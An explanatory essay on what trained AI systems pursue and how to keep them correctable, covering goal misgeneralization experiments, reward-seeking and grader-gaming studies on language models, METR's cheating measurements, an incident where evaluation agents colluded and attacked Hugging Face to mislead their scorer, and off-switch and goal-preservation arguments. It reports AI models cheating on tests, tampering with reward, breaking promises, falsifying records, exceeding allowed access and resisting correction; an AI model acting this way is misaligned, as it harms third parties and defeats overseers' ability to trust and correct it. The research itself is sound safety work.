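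On Putnam's view of reference, the right answer depends partly on the samples from which the agent learned the concept. But natural water contains a trace of deuterium, so the samples alone may not decide whether heavy water counts as water. People usually settle such cases by asking why they wanted the thing. Heavy water is harmful in large amounts, so someone who wanted water to drink has a good reason to exclude it, while someone who wanted water to fill a moat does not. An agent that wants water for no further reason can't settle the question this way.

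An agent may also prefer one interpretation because it is easier to satisfy. If the forest agent decides that "forest" always meant stored carbon, and decides this because charcoal is easy to produce, it is doing what the chess player did when it rigged its evidence to show that losing was good. A reinterpretation is more credible if the agent would have accepted the reasons for it before knowing which interpretation would be easier to satisfy.

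The 2025 essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* argues that agents built from language models may reinterpret their goals just by thinking about them. Its example is "SuperClaude", an imagined successor to Anthropic's Claude models that is kind, helpful and able to work on long tasks. Such an agent has to keep track of why it is doing things. When it finishes sorting product reviews, it asks what the sorting was for and remembers that it was evaluating a product because a user wanted it to. The same habit might lead it to ask why it does what users want. Its training never stated a highest goal in words, so it would have to work one out from its own tendencies.

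The agent might conclude that its goal is to be helpful, as its makers intended. But it might also decide that "helpfulness" means following whatever suggestions appear earlier in its working text, which doesn't require any humans. Or it might decide that preventing harm comes first, and that this means forcing people to be safe. To test an interpretation, the agent could ask what the goal would imply if it ran the world. That situation is very unlike its training, so nobody may have checked the answer it reaches.

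The essay adds that such an agent may then try to make its conclusion permanent. Once it realizes that its goals compete for time, and that a later version of itself might neglect the most important one, it has a reason to rank them and protect the ranking. This could preserve good goals. But the agent would first want to be sure which goals are really its own, and might then lock in a mistaken interpretation of them.

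Little direct evidence supports the argument. As of September 2025, the essay's author had found no experiment on how extended reasoning about goals changes them. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which tested whether GPT-4-era models would sensibly move from a subgoal back to the larger goal it served. The other evidence is anecdotal. In long conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o fairly often claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. In the author's session with Claude Opus 4.1, the model came up with the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting its goals, without being prompted to.

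## What trained systems turn out to pursue

One session in which a model expresses worry about its future self is weak evidence of what the model pursues. Experiments can provide stronger evidence, and researchers have run several kinds. They have moved the object an agent seemed to pursue, edited the agent's neural network, and given language models false beliefs about how graders would score them.

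### Why training can't settle it

Suppose the trust trained its forest agent in years when living trees kept the hillside green and the inspector gave high scores to hillsides that were green and alive. An agent that wants living trees, one that wants a green hillside and one that wants the score would all have sent crews to the same fires. Bayes' rule shows how little the trust can learn from that. For two hypotheses about the goal, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and the observed behaviour $D$,

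$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

If both hypotheses predict the behaviour equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and even ten thousand training runs don't change the odds. The trust then has only its prior guess about which goals training tends to produce. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues expect training to favour stand-ins that are simpler than the intended goal or that produce reward more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

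To find out which hypothesis is more likely, a researcher needs a situation in which the hypotheses predict different behavior. She can separate the outcome from the feature that used to accompany it, tell the system that its grader is faulty, or alter the system's internal representation and watch what changes.

| Test | Wants living trees | Wants a green hillside | Wants the score |
|---|---|---|---|
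| Drought browns the oaks while bracken turns a felled slope green | Waters the oaks | Tends the bracken | Does whichever it expects the inspector to reward |
| The trust reveals that the inspector looks only at the roadside | Guards the whole forest as before | Changes nothing | Moves the guards to the road |
| Researchers edit the agent's model so that the southern valley has no living trees but still looks green | Replants the valley | Changes nothing | Replants only if it expects the inspector to notice |

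The first test can separate only the features the researcher thought of. In the second, the agent may realize it is being tested. An edit to the network may change more than the researcher intended.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Early experiments trained agents in video games and then broke correlations that had held during training. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was placed at random. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skill in an unfamiliar situation but uses it for something other than what earned the reward. The reward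 was correct, since it only ever came from the coin.

An agent that ignores coins still often reaches them by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The follow-up suggests that the ordinary agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. Its success rate was therefore almost no evidence that it was pursuing coins.

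The agent might have learned to go right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept going right and passed through. The researchers also examined the agent's *critic*, a value function that helps train the part that acts but doesn't choose moves itself. The critic gave its highest values to positions just left of the wall, and whether a coin was there made no discernible difference. So the agent's behaviour followed one stand-in for the coin, going right, while its value function favoured another, being next to the wall. Predicting the agent's behaviour from its value function would therefore have given the wrong answer.

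Goal misgeneralization fell sharply when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. A maze game required more variation. The agent, a mouse, had learned to find cheese in the top-right corner and went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a growing region around the corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

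In another maze, the same researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training was equally consistent with pursuing yellow things and pursuing lines, so choosing the gem was a mistake only because the designers intended it to pursue lines. This is an example of Fodor's disjunction problem in a trained network.

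In a third game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When Langosco and colleagues gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had. As with Byrnes's phone, credit for the reward had spread to the means, in this case from opening chests to collecting keys.

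Describing these networks as having goals needs defence, because a network that has merely memorized moves can also end up in the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable a path $\tau$ would be for agents pursuing various rewards, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and for policies that pursue nothing, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. If the path earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with only 0.07 for the path of a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

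These experiments show how a system can learn to pursue a feature correlated with an outcome instead of the outcome itself. Nothing in them suggests that the networks had any concept of being scored, so they can't show whether a system would choose a good score over the outcome.

### Editing the destination

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the mouse networks, which had 3.5 million parameters and had learned to find cheese in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at some point between the cheese and the top-right corner, it chose the cheese roughly 71 per cent of the time. The researchers could predict its choice 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances, such as that from the point of choice to the cheese. The network seems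 to have had both goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, with high values where the cheese is. The researchers then changed one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the computation, setting it high at a different position in one of these channels. The network often walked to that position and ignored the real cheese.

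The edits only partly controlled where the network went. On a measure of how readily it took the direct path to a chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all eleven scored 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the researchers had not found. The researchers also had difficulty steering it to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

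As a check, the researchers replaced the activations in the eleven channels with activations from other mazes. The network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, information about where the cheese is.

Changing the network's cheese signal changed where it went, but there is some evidence that the signal itself was not its goal. After the edit the signal was already high, and the network still crossed the maze. A system that pursued only a high signal would have had no reason to move. This evidence is weak, because so small a network probably can't represent its own signal as something to aim for.

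In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found whole plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent's designers gave it no explicit world-model. The researchers guessed that it would nonetheless represent two things about each square: the direction from which it would next step onto it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They trained simple classifiers to read both from the network's activity, and these did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. The predictions across a board usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The plans improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves before starting.

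The researchers then changed the agent's plans by editing the network. In 200 levels with a short and a long route, they made the network represent the agent as never stepping on the short path, and pushed it towards the first square of the long one. The agent took the long route and solved the level 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30 per cent for edits in random directions. When they edited the route of a box instead, they succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random edits.

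So an agent can learn to plan with concepts of future states of the world even though nobody built a planner into it. But the edits changed only how the agent solved the puzzle. When its short route was ruled out, it still put every box on a target, and the experiment doesn't show whether that was its goal or it was pursuing something else that comes with solving the puzzle.

### Models that think about their graders

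Language models are trained on a lot of text about training, graders and reward, so they could plausibly aim at the grader's verdict. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks whose scoring it could exploit, at first by flattery. The model occasionally went on to tamper with its own reward, though none of the earlier tasks had taught it to. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that a model which learned to cheat in real training environments for coding began to misbehave in unrelated settings.

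*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the second study as evidence that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target distinct from doing the task. The paper also discusses *inoculation prompting*, or telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, which partly prevents the spread. The model still cheats and is still rewarded for it, so how the model interprets the cheating seems to affect what else it learns.

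*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the reasoning that models write out before they answer. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario a task presents. OpenAI reports that metagaming increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models, across alignment tests, capability tests and games. A reader who asked about ordinary jobs such as fixing bugs was told that the reasoning there was "often pretty similarly obsessed" with what the grader might check.

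A critical essay, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, reviews the published transcripts and questions whether they all show metagaming. One reply points out that Schoen and Nitishinskaya never called metagaming harmful in itself. A model may think about how it will be graded without being motivated by the grade, just as a student who wonders how an exam will be marked may still care about the subject. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses this distinction in its coding scheme. In the study, a user claims to be one of the assistant's graders, and a second model reads the assistant's private reasoning. The second model records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to comply, or expresses suspicion of a test.

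Models don't write down everything that influences them. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also weakened the model's internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is the third test applied to a language model, and it shows that the representation influenced the model's behaviour. Approval need not have been the model's main goal, though, since a journalist who forgot what her editor liked would also have more articles rejected, even if she cared more about something else.

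### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's reasoning may leave out what motivates it, so Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured behaviour instead. They asked whether a model would act differently if it believed that its grader rewarded something else. Telling the model this in the prompt works badly, because a capable model may suspect a test. When they tried such prompts on GPT-5.5, it treated them as a test and wrote the code the user would want.

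They therefore changed the belief through further training on invented documents. The steps were:

1. Choose two ways of doing something, such as building a list in Python with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension".
2. Write thousands of articles, memos and manuals that imply that the grader prefers one way and the model's users or developers prefer the other. The documents describe what people and graders prefer, never what AI models do, so that the model can't just imitate.
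3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they choose each way.

The opposition in the second step matters because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models assumed that the others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too.

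Let $p_1$ be the rate at which a model writes comprehensions when it believes that the grader wants them and the developer wants loops, and $p_2$ the rate when it believes the reverse. The measure is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader. Before relying on the method, the researchers tested it on three models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time.

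They then applied it to versions of o3 that OpenAI saved at different points during capabilities training, before any safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose as training went on. Preferences changed comparatively little in contests that didn't involve the grader, such as users against developers.

The plainest result concerns honesty. The model has promised a supervisor something, and it can finish its task only by breaking the promise.

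| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Factor by which the odds differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. When documents led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership cared more about finishing. It broke its promise more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and about as often when it had no documents.

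Training a model to cheat made this tendency stronger. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards whatever the grader was said to prefer, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 more honest, probably because so much of their text was about honesty, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out other side effects. The o3 results also come from unfinished models. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the o3 that OpenAI released scored lower than two earlier versions, and a reader thought safety training was the likely reason. The metagaming researchers have also seen reasoning about reward increase again when a model got more capabilities training after its safety training, though they haven't studied this in depth.

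### Cheating on a test of ability

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used strategies that the tasks ruled out. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

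| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a long task may have been unable to do it honestly, or may have been able to but found cheating easier, and the score doesn't show which. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so some of the cheating may come from misunderstanding what the task allows.

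METR found it mildly reassuring that the misconduct was so open, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse tendencies too. METR might worry more if later models showed much less misconduct, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A drop in visible cheating could mean either that a model pursues the outcome itself or that it pursues a favorable verdict and has become better at getting one.

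### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent had to exploit a flaw in a given program and hand in a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

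Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw in the program couldn't be exploited. This accidentally set up the first of the three tests, since the agents couldn't achieve the outcome but might still get a passing score. They looked for a way to make the scorer pass them, whereas an agent that wanted only to do the task as set would have reported that it couldn't.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they spent days trying to understand and mislead it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for information about the scorer. Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that the agents were stealing answers (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation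 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack, and that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

Other behaviour is harder to explain if each agent was only pursuing its own score. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. Cotra found that agents often tried to help the group even when doing so didn't help with their own task. Perhaps their goal was for at least one agent to get a passing score, or perhaps training had taught them to cooperate and they helped with the cheating because that was what the group was doing.

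METR also found it odd that the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but did not try to hide their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read. One explanation METR offers is that training had taught the agents not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning. If so, their picture of the scorer came partly from past experience rather than from working out what this scorer could see.

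These conclusions rest largely on the agents' written reasons. There was so much text that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI systems, which were often unreliable. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

### What "reward hacking" names

People commonly call all of this reward hacking. Byrnes uses the term for getting a high reward during reinforcement learning in ways that the reward's designers didn't want, so he objected to applying it to o3's lies in deployment. The term doesn't fit the CoinRun agent either, because that agent failed to get a well-designed reward.

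Byrnes saw two ways in which o3 could have learned to cheat. It might have earned reward in training by cheating to get some answers right. Or its training might have prevented cheating but still pushed it to get results by any means, which led it to lie and cheat once people used it. Only the first involves reward hacking. According to the reply to the critic of the metagaming work, observed successful reward hacking remained very low during the part of training in which reasoning about graders increased. So a model may come to think about its grader without having earned much reward by cheating, though some cheating may have gone undetected.

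One of Byrnes's readers proposed keeping "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" when a model exploits the wording of a task in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues reserve "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Separate terms are useful because a model can do any one of these things without the others. For example, a model that sincerely tries to please an accurate grader is seeking reward but not hacking it. The camouflaged moths got past the birds' eyesight without seeking anything.

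A drive for the score best explains the broken promises, because the two copies of o3 had different beliefs about what the grader wanted and behaved very differently. It also explains why agents that already had the right answers kept working on the scorer. It does not explain as well why some agents gave up their own chances.

Cheating could instead be a habit learned in training that models now follow without aiming at a reward. This would explain why some models cheat in deployment, and perhaps why the agents reasoned without regard to who might read it. A model with a fixed habit of cheating wouldn't become honest on learning that the grader values honesty. But a model could also have learned a habit of finding out what will be checked and doing that, and it would then respond to the documents just as o3 did.

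The models may instead have a distorted idea of the task. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought the agents were perhaps just trying very hard to complete their task, and misleading the evaluator had become a useful step. METR's remark about the wording of instructions fits this reading, and so does the effect of telling a model in training that cheating is allowed. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an example, a user asks o3 for an odd number, and o3 sees that a grader rewards even numbers and knowingly gives an even one.

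None of these observations shows whether a model wants the score for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues approval only as a means, for example to avoid retraining that would change its other goals. The trust would face the same uncertainty if its forest agent moved the guards to the roadside. To find out more, the trust could try to convince the agent that nobody will read this month's score and that the score won't affect its training or future work. An agent that wants the score itself would still move the guards, but one that used the score only to protect itself would have no reason to. An agent acting from habit might also move them, at least for a while.

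## Giving an AI system a goal about the world and keeping it correctable

If the trust finds that its agent wants the score, it can retrain the agent and hope for a better result, or try to edit the agent's network so that it wants living trees. Byrnes and Wentworth have each described how such an edit might work. Succeeding would create a new problem, because an agent that wants living trees has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, even when the trust has made a mistake.

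### Attaching value to a concept

In 2023 Byrnes described a plan for aligning a future AI whose code keeps its beliefs separate from its desires. He called the plan "mediocre" and used human flourishing as his example of a goal. It goes roughly like this:

1. Let the AI learn about the world, for instance by watching videos, until it has a concept of human flourishing. It needs one to understand people who use the phrase.
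2. Record which of its artificial neurons are active when somebody in a video says "human flourishing".
3. Check that these neurons represent flourishing and not something that tends to accompany it.
4. Give the concept a very high valence, and perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero.
5. Let the AI plan as before. It will now find a thought attractive to the extent that the thought involves people flourishing.

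The edit has the same role as the admired person who praised the moon, and the AI should refuse to fool itself about flourishing for the same reason that the moon-lover refuses the paper disc. The AI should also do chores such as recharging a battery. Recharging has no appeal in itself, but the thought of recharging in order to help people flourish later does. No real AI could trace every chore back to its purpose, so Byrnes would let useful habits acquire some valence of their own. The AI might then come to prefer the habits to flourishing, but he hopes it won't, because a means usually gets less valence than the end it serves.

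Checking what the neurons represent is harder than it sounds. They might represent a person saying "human flourishing", or a person saying it in a video, rather than human flourishing itself. Suppose the trust follows the plan with "the forest is standing". It could play silent footage of an oak wood, and neurons that represent talk about forests should stay inactive. Footage of a forester talking in a car park would help less, because talk about forests also makes a listener think of forests. Neither clip would show whether the neurons represent real forests or pictures of them. Byrnes thinks it especially important that the AI regard the real world as real and videos as not real, and he suspects that this may take some training in a robot body. Footage of oaks also wouldn't show whether the concept covers plastic trees. The trust would have to think of that possibility and test it with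 footage of plastic trees.

The programmers also have to make the edit after the AI understands flourishing but before it becomes able and willing to hide its thoughts or make copies of itself. Even if they do, Byrnes says he doesn't know what the AI would do next. It might, for example, stop people from changing themselves into something that no longer matches its concept of a human. He had become more pessimistic about the plan by the time he wrote *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025).

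### Redirecting a search

Wentworth made a similar proposal in 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that the network has a concept of whatever people want it to aim at, as his natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, and that it has developed a general-purpose search, a process that can take in any goal and look for ways to achieve it. The programmers would use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, to find both, and then rewire the network so that the search aims at the concept.

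Byrnes expects the code itself to separate beliefs from desires, while Wentworth expects training to produce whatever structure there is. If Wentworth's assumptions hold, the edit removes the risk that training has instilled an unintended goal, but people still have to choose the right target. He guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express in the network's concepts than "human values". He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could then be fatal.

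In the discussion below the essay, a critic doubted that trained systems will contain such a search. The critic argued that a network that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans, so much depends on which few plans it generates, and changing how it ranks them may not help. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts serve many goals. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a rough guide to any destination. He also described a colleague who had organized online events, found housing for thirteen people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, and concluded that something in the man's head evidently accepts new goals. Wentworth would replace only the top-level goal and let the search keep setting its own subgoals.

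The critic accepted this as a plausible design but still expected real systems to be more specialized. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose stored endgames would be useless if somebody asked it to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning. A forest agent that had spent years learning to please its inspector might likewise be clumsy at saving trees after the edit. The trust could tolerate this if there were few rival systems, but it would be a more serious problem if the trust had to compete with people who left their agents' goals alone.

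The maze-solving mouse experiment is a small-scale version of this proposal, and its edits only partly controlled where the mouse went. An edit that leaves part of the old goal in place would be much more worrying in a system that can plan how to evade its overseers.

### Why the agent would refuse correction

Suppose the trust makes its edit, later discovers that the agent's concept of a tree includes plastic ones, and plans a correction. The agent predicts that after the correction it would guard the forest, leaving 80 hectares standing. It blocks the correction because it can then cover the hillside with plastic trees and count 100 hectares.

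Now suppose the concept was right all along, and a plastics company offers to change it. The agent predicts that it would then leave 5 hectares of living trees instead of 80, and it refuses. The trust is delighted with this refusal, but the agent has made the same calculation as before. As a general argument:

1. An agent that wants an outcome judges every plan, including a plan to change its goal, by the goal it has now.
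2. With a different goal, it would usually bring about less of what it now wants.
3. So it will refuse to change its goal, and will resist the change if it can.
4. This is true whether or not its present goal is the one its designers intended.
5. So whatever keeps the agent from corrupting its goal also keeps its designers from correcting it.

The second step is most convincing for goals about the distant future. Byrnes imagines a man leading a years-long project to prevent nuclear war. The man refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is, because taking it would harm the project.

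Byrnes considers this a very strong default but not a law, since an agent can have other desires that favour changing. For example, people often welcome how their desires change over the decades and call it getting wiser, though a cynic might say they have no choice and are making the best of it. One of Byrnes's readers doubts that the human example applies to a much more capable AI, because most people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

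The argument also assumes that the agent foresees how a correction would change its behaviour and is sure what its goal is. Each of the main proposals for keeping an agent correctable changes one of these conditions.

### Judging by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019, later revised) describes how an agent can tamper with its reward function by rewriting the program that computes it or by interfering with the feedback that trains it. In one example, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself an update that always gives the maximum reward. Blocking a legitimate update also counts as tampering, so preventing tampering overlaps with keeping an agent correctable.

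They draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects to see when an agent has a reason to tamper. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to the reward. The diagrams can rule out such a reason but can't establish one, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

Scoring the future with today's reward program is called *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. Like the state agent, an agent built this way gains nothing by installing a program that always awards the maximum. But tomorrow's program may still affect what the agent does tomorrow, so a designer has to decide whether the agent should take this into account when it plans.

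Suppose the agent that counts plastic trees can block the trust's correction at the cost of one hectare.

| How the agent forecasts its own behaviour | Score if it allows the correction | Score if it blocks the correction | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will act on whatever reward function it then has | 80 | 99 | Blocks it |
| It will go on acting on today's reward function | 100 | 99 | Allows it |

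These are the realistic and ignorant agents from the work on self-modification. A designer who wants a correctable agent might therefore choose the ignorant one.

That agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to block the correction, but it doesn't value the correction either. If cutting the cable that carries updates would save a hectare, it would cut the cable. It also plans badly, because it relies on a forecast that its designers know is false. It might buy 95 hectares of plastic trees the day before a correction that will make it throw them away. The analysis by Everitt et al. covers agents that optimize the objective their designers wrote down, and doesn't address whether training would produce one.

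### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent that is unsure about its goal might welcome correction as information about that goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

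Say the forest agent is considering a controlled burn. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the burn is worth +10 to the trust and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. Its choices have these expected values:

- Acting at once: $0.6\times 10-0.4\times 20=-2$
- Switching itself off: $0$
- Deferring to a human who knows which case it is: $0.6\times 10+0.4\times 0=6$

Deferring is best because the human stops the burn exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. This is because the human's decision gives the robot free and reliable information, which can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

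Waiting can be better than both acting and stopping only if the human's choice depends on the plan's value. If lightning operated the switch, waiting would be worth some average of acting and stopping, which is never more than the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Nate Soares and others, who tried to make an agent accept being switched off by adding to its utility function. At best, that agent was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

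The incentive disappears as the robot becomes more certain. Let $p$ be the probability that the burn is worth +10. Acting is worth $30p-20$ and deferring is worth $10p$. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with the same fixed probability whether or not the burn is worth +10.

| Probability that the burn is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an informed human | Gain over the next best option | Human error rate above which the agent stops deferring |
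|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that is 99 per cent sure it is right will override a human who is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Overriding the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But the agent applies the same reasoning to any overseer whose judgment it trusts less than its own.

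Later work confirms that this doesn't depend on the details of their model. They assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human errors follow a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon let the human send messages about what she wants. They conclude that the AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

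One objection is that an agent that keeps learning what people want will stop deferring to them once it thinks it knows. One reply is that people don't need an off switch if the agent really does know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't accept this reply in general, because a robot that knows exactly what a person values may still lack a fact that she has, and may fail to avoid a disaster that she can foresee. An agent that knew it might lack such facts would have a reason to keep asking.

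The method keeps an agent correctable only about possibilities it still takes seriously, so the more troubling case is an agent that is certain and wrong. Suppose every hypothesis the forest agent started with counts plastic trees. The agent watches the trust and becomes confident in the hypothesis that fits best. The trust then needs the switch more than ever, but the agent sees no gain in letting anyone use it.

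*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, at each of which the AI chooses between acting alone and asking. The original game is the special case in which oversight can only approve an action or end everything. In the extended model, the AI asks because of the rewards it has learned to expect, so it doesn't need built-in doubt about what people want. This avoids the objection about certainty, but the AI's deference then depends on someone setting the rewards correctly, including for situations in which acting alone would earn a large reward.

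### Wanting to be corrected

Perhaps designers should make the agent want to accept correction. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* uses Yudkowsky's distinction between a *sovereign* AI and a *corrigible* one. A sovereign AI is one that people could safely let reshape the future with no way to stop it, so its goal would have to be almost exactly right. A corrigible AI has imperfect goals but follows instructions and doesn't seize control.

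Carlsmith thinks designers should aim for the corrigible kind and rely more on motives about actions than on motives about long-term results. The AI would reject a plan because the plan involves deceiving its overseers, as an honest person rejects a lie without weighing the consequences. Such motives can be imperfect and still work. He compares them to image classifiers, which don't match human judgment on every picture but are reliable enough to use. A forest agent with a faulty concept of a tree would do only limited harm if it were firmly averse to obstructing the trust.

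However, the aversion has to outweigh what the agent would gain by blocking the correction. Suppose the agent treats blocking it as a loss of 30 hectares. That is enough if covering the hill with plastic would gain it 20. If the same agent ran a forest ten times the size, it would gain 200 and would block the correction. A designer can make the aversion absolute, but an agent that still wants plastic trees then has a reason to look for a way to get them that doesn't count as obstruction. It might schedule so much urgent work that the trust never has a free week for the correction. Alignment researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem, and Carlsmith acknowledges that his case for such motives doesn't solve it.

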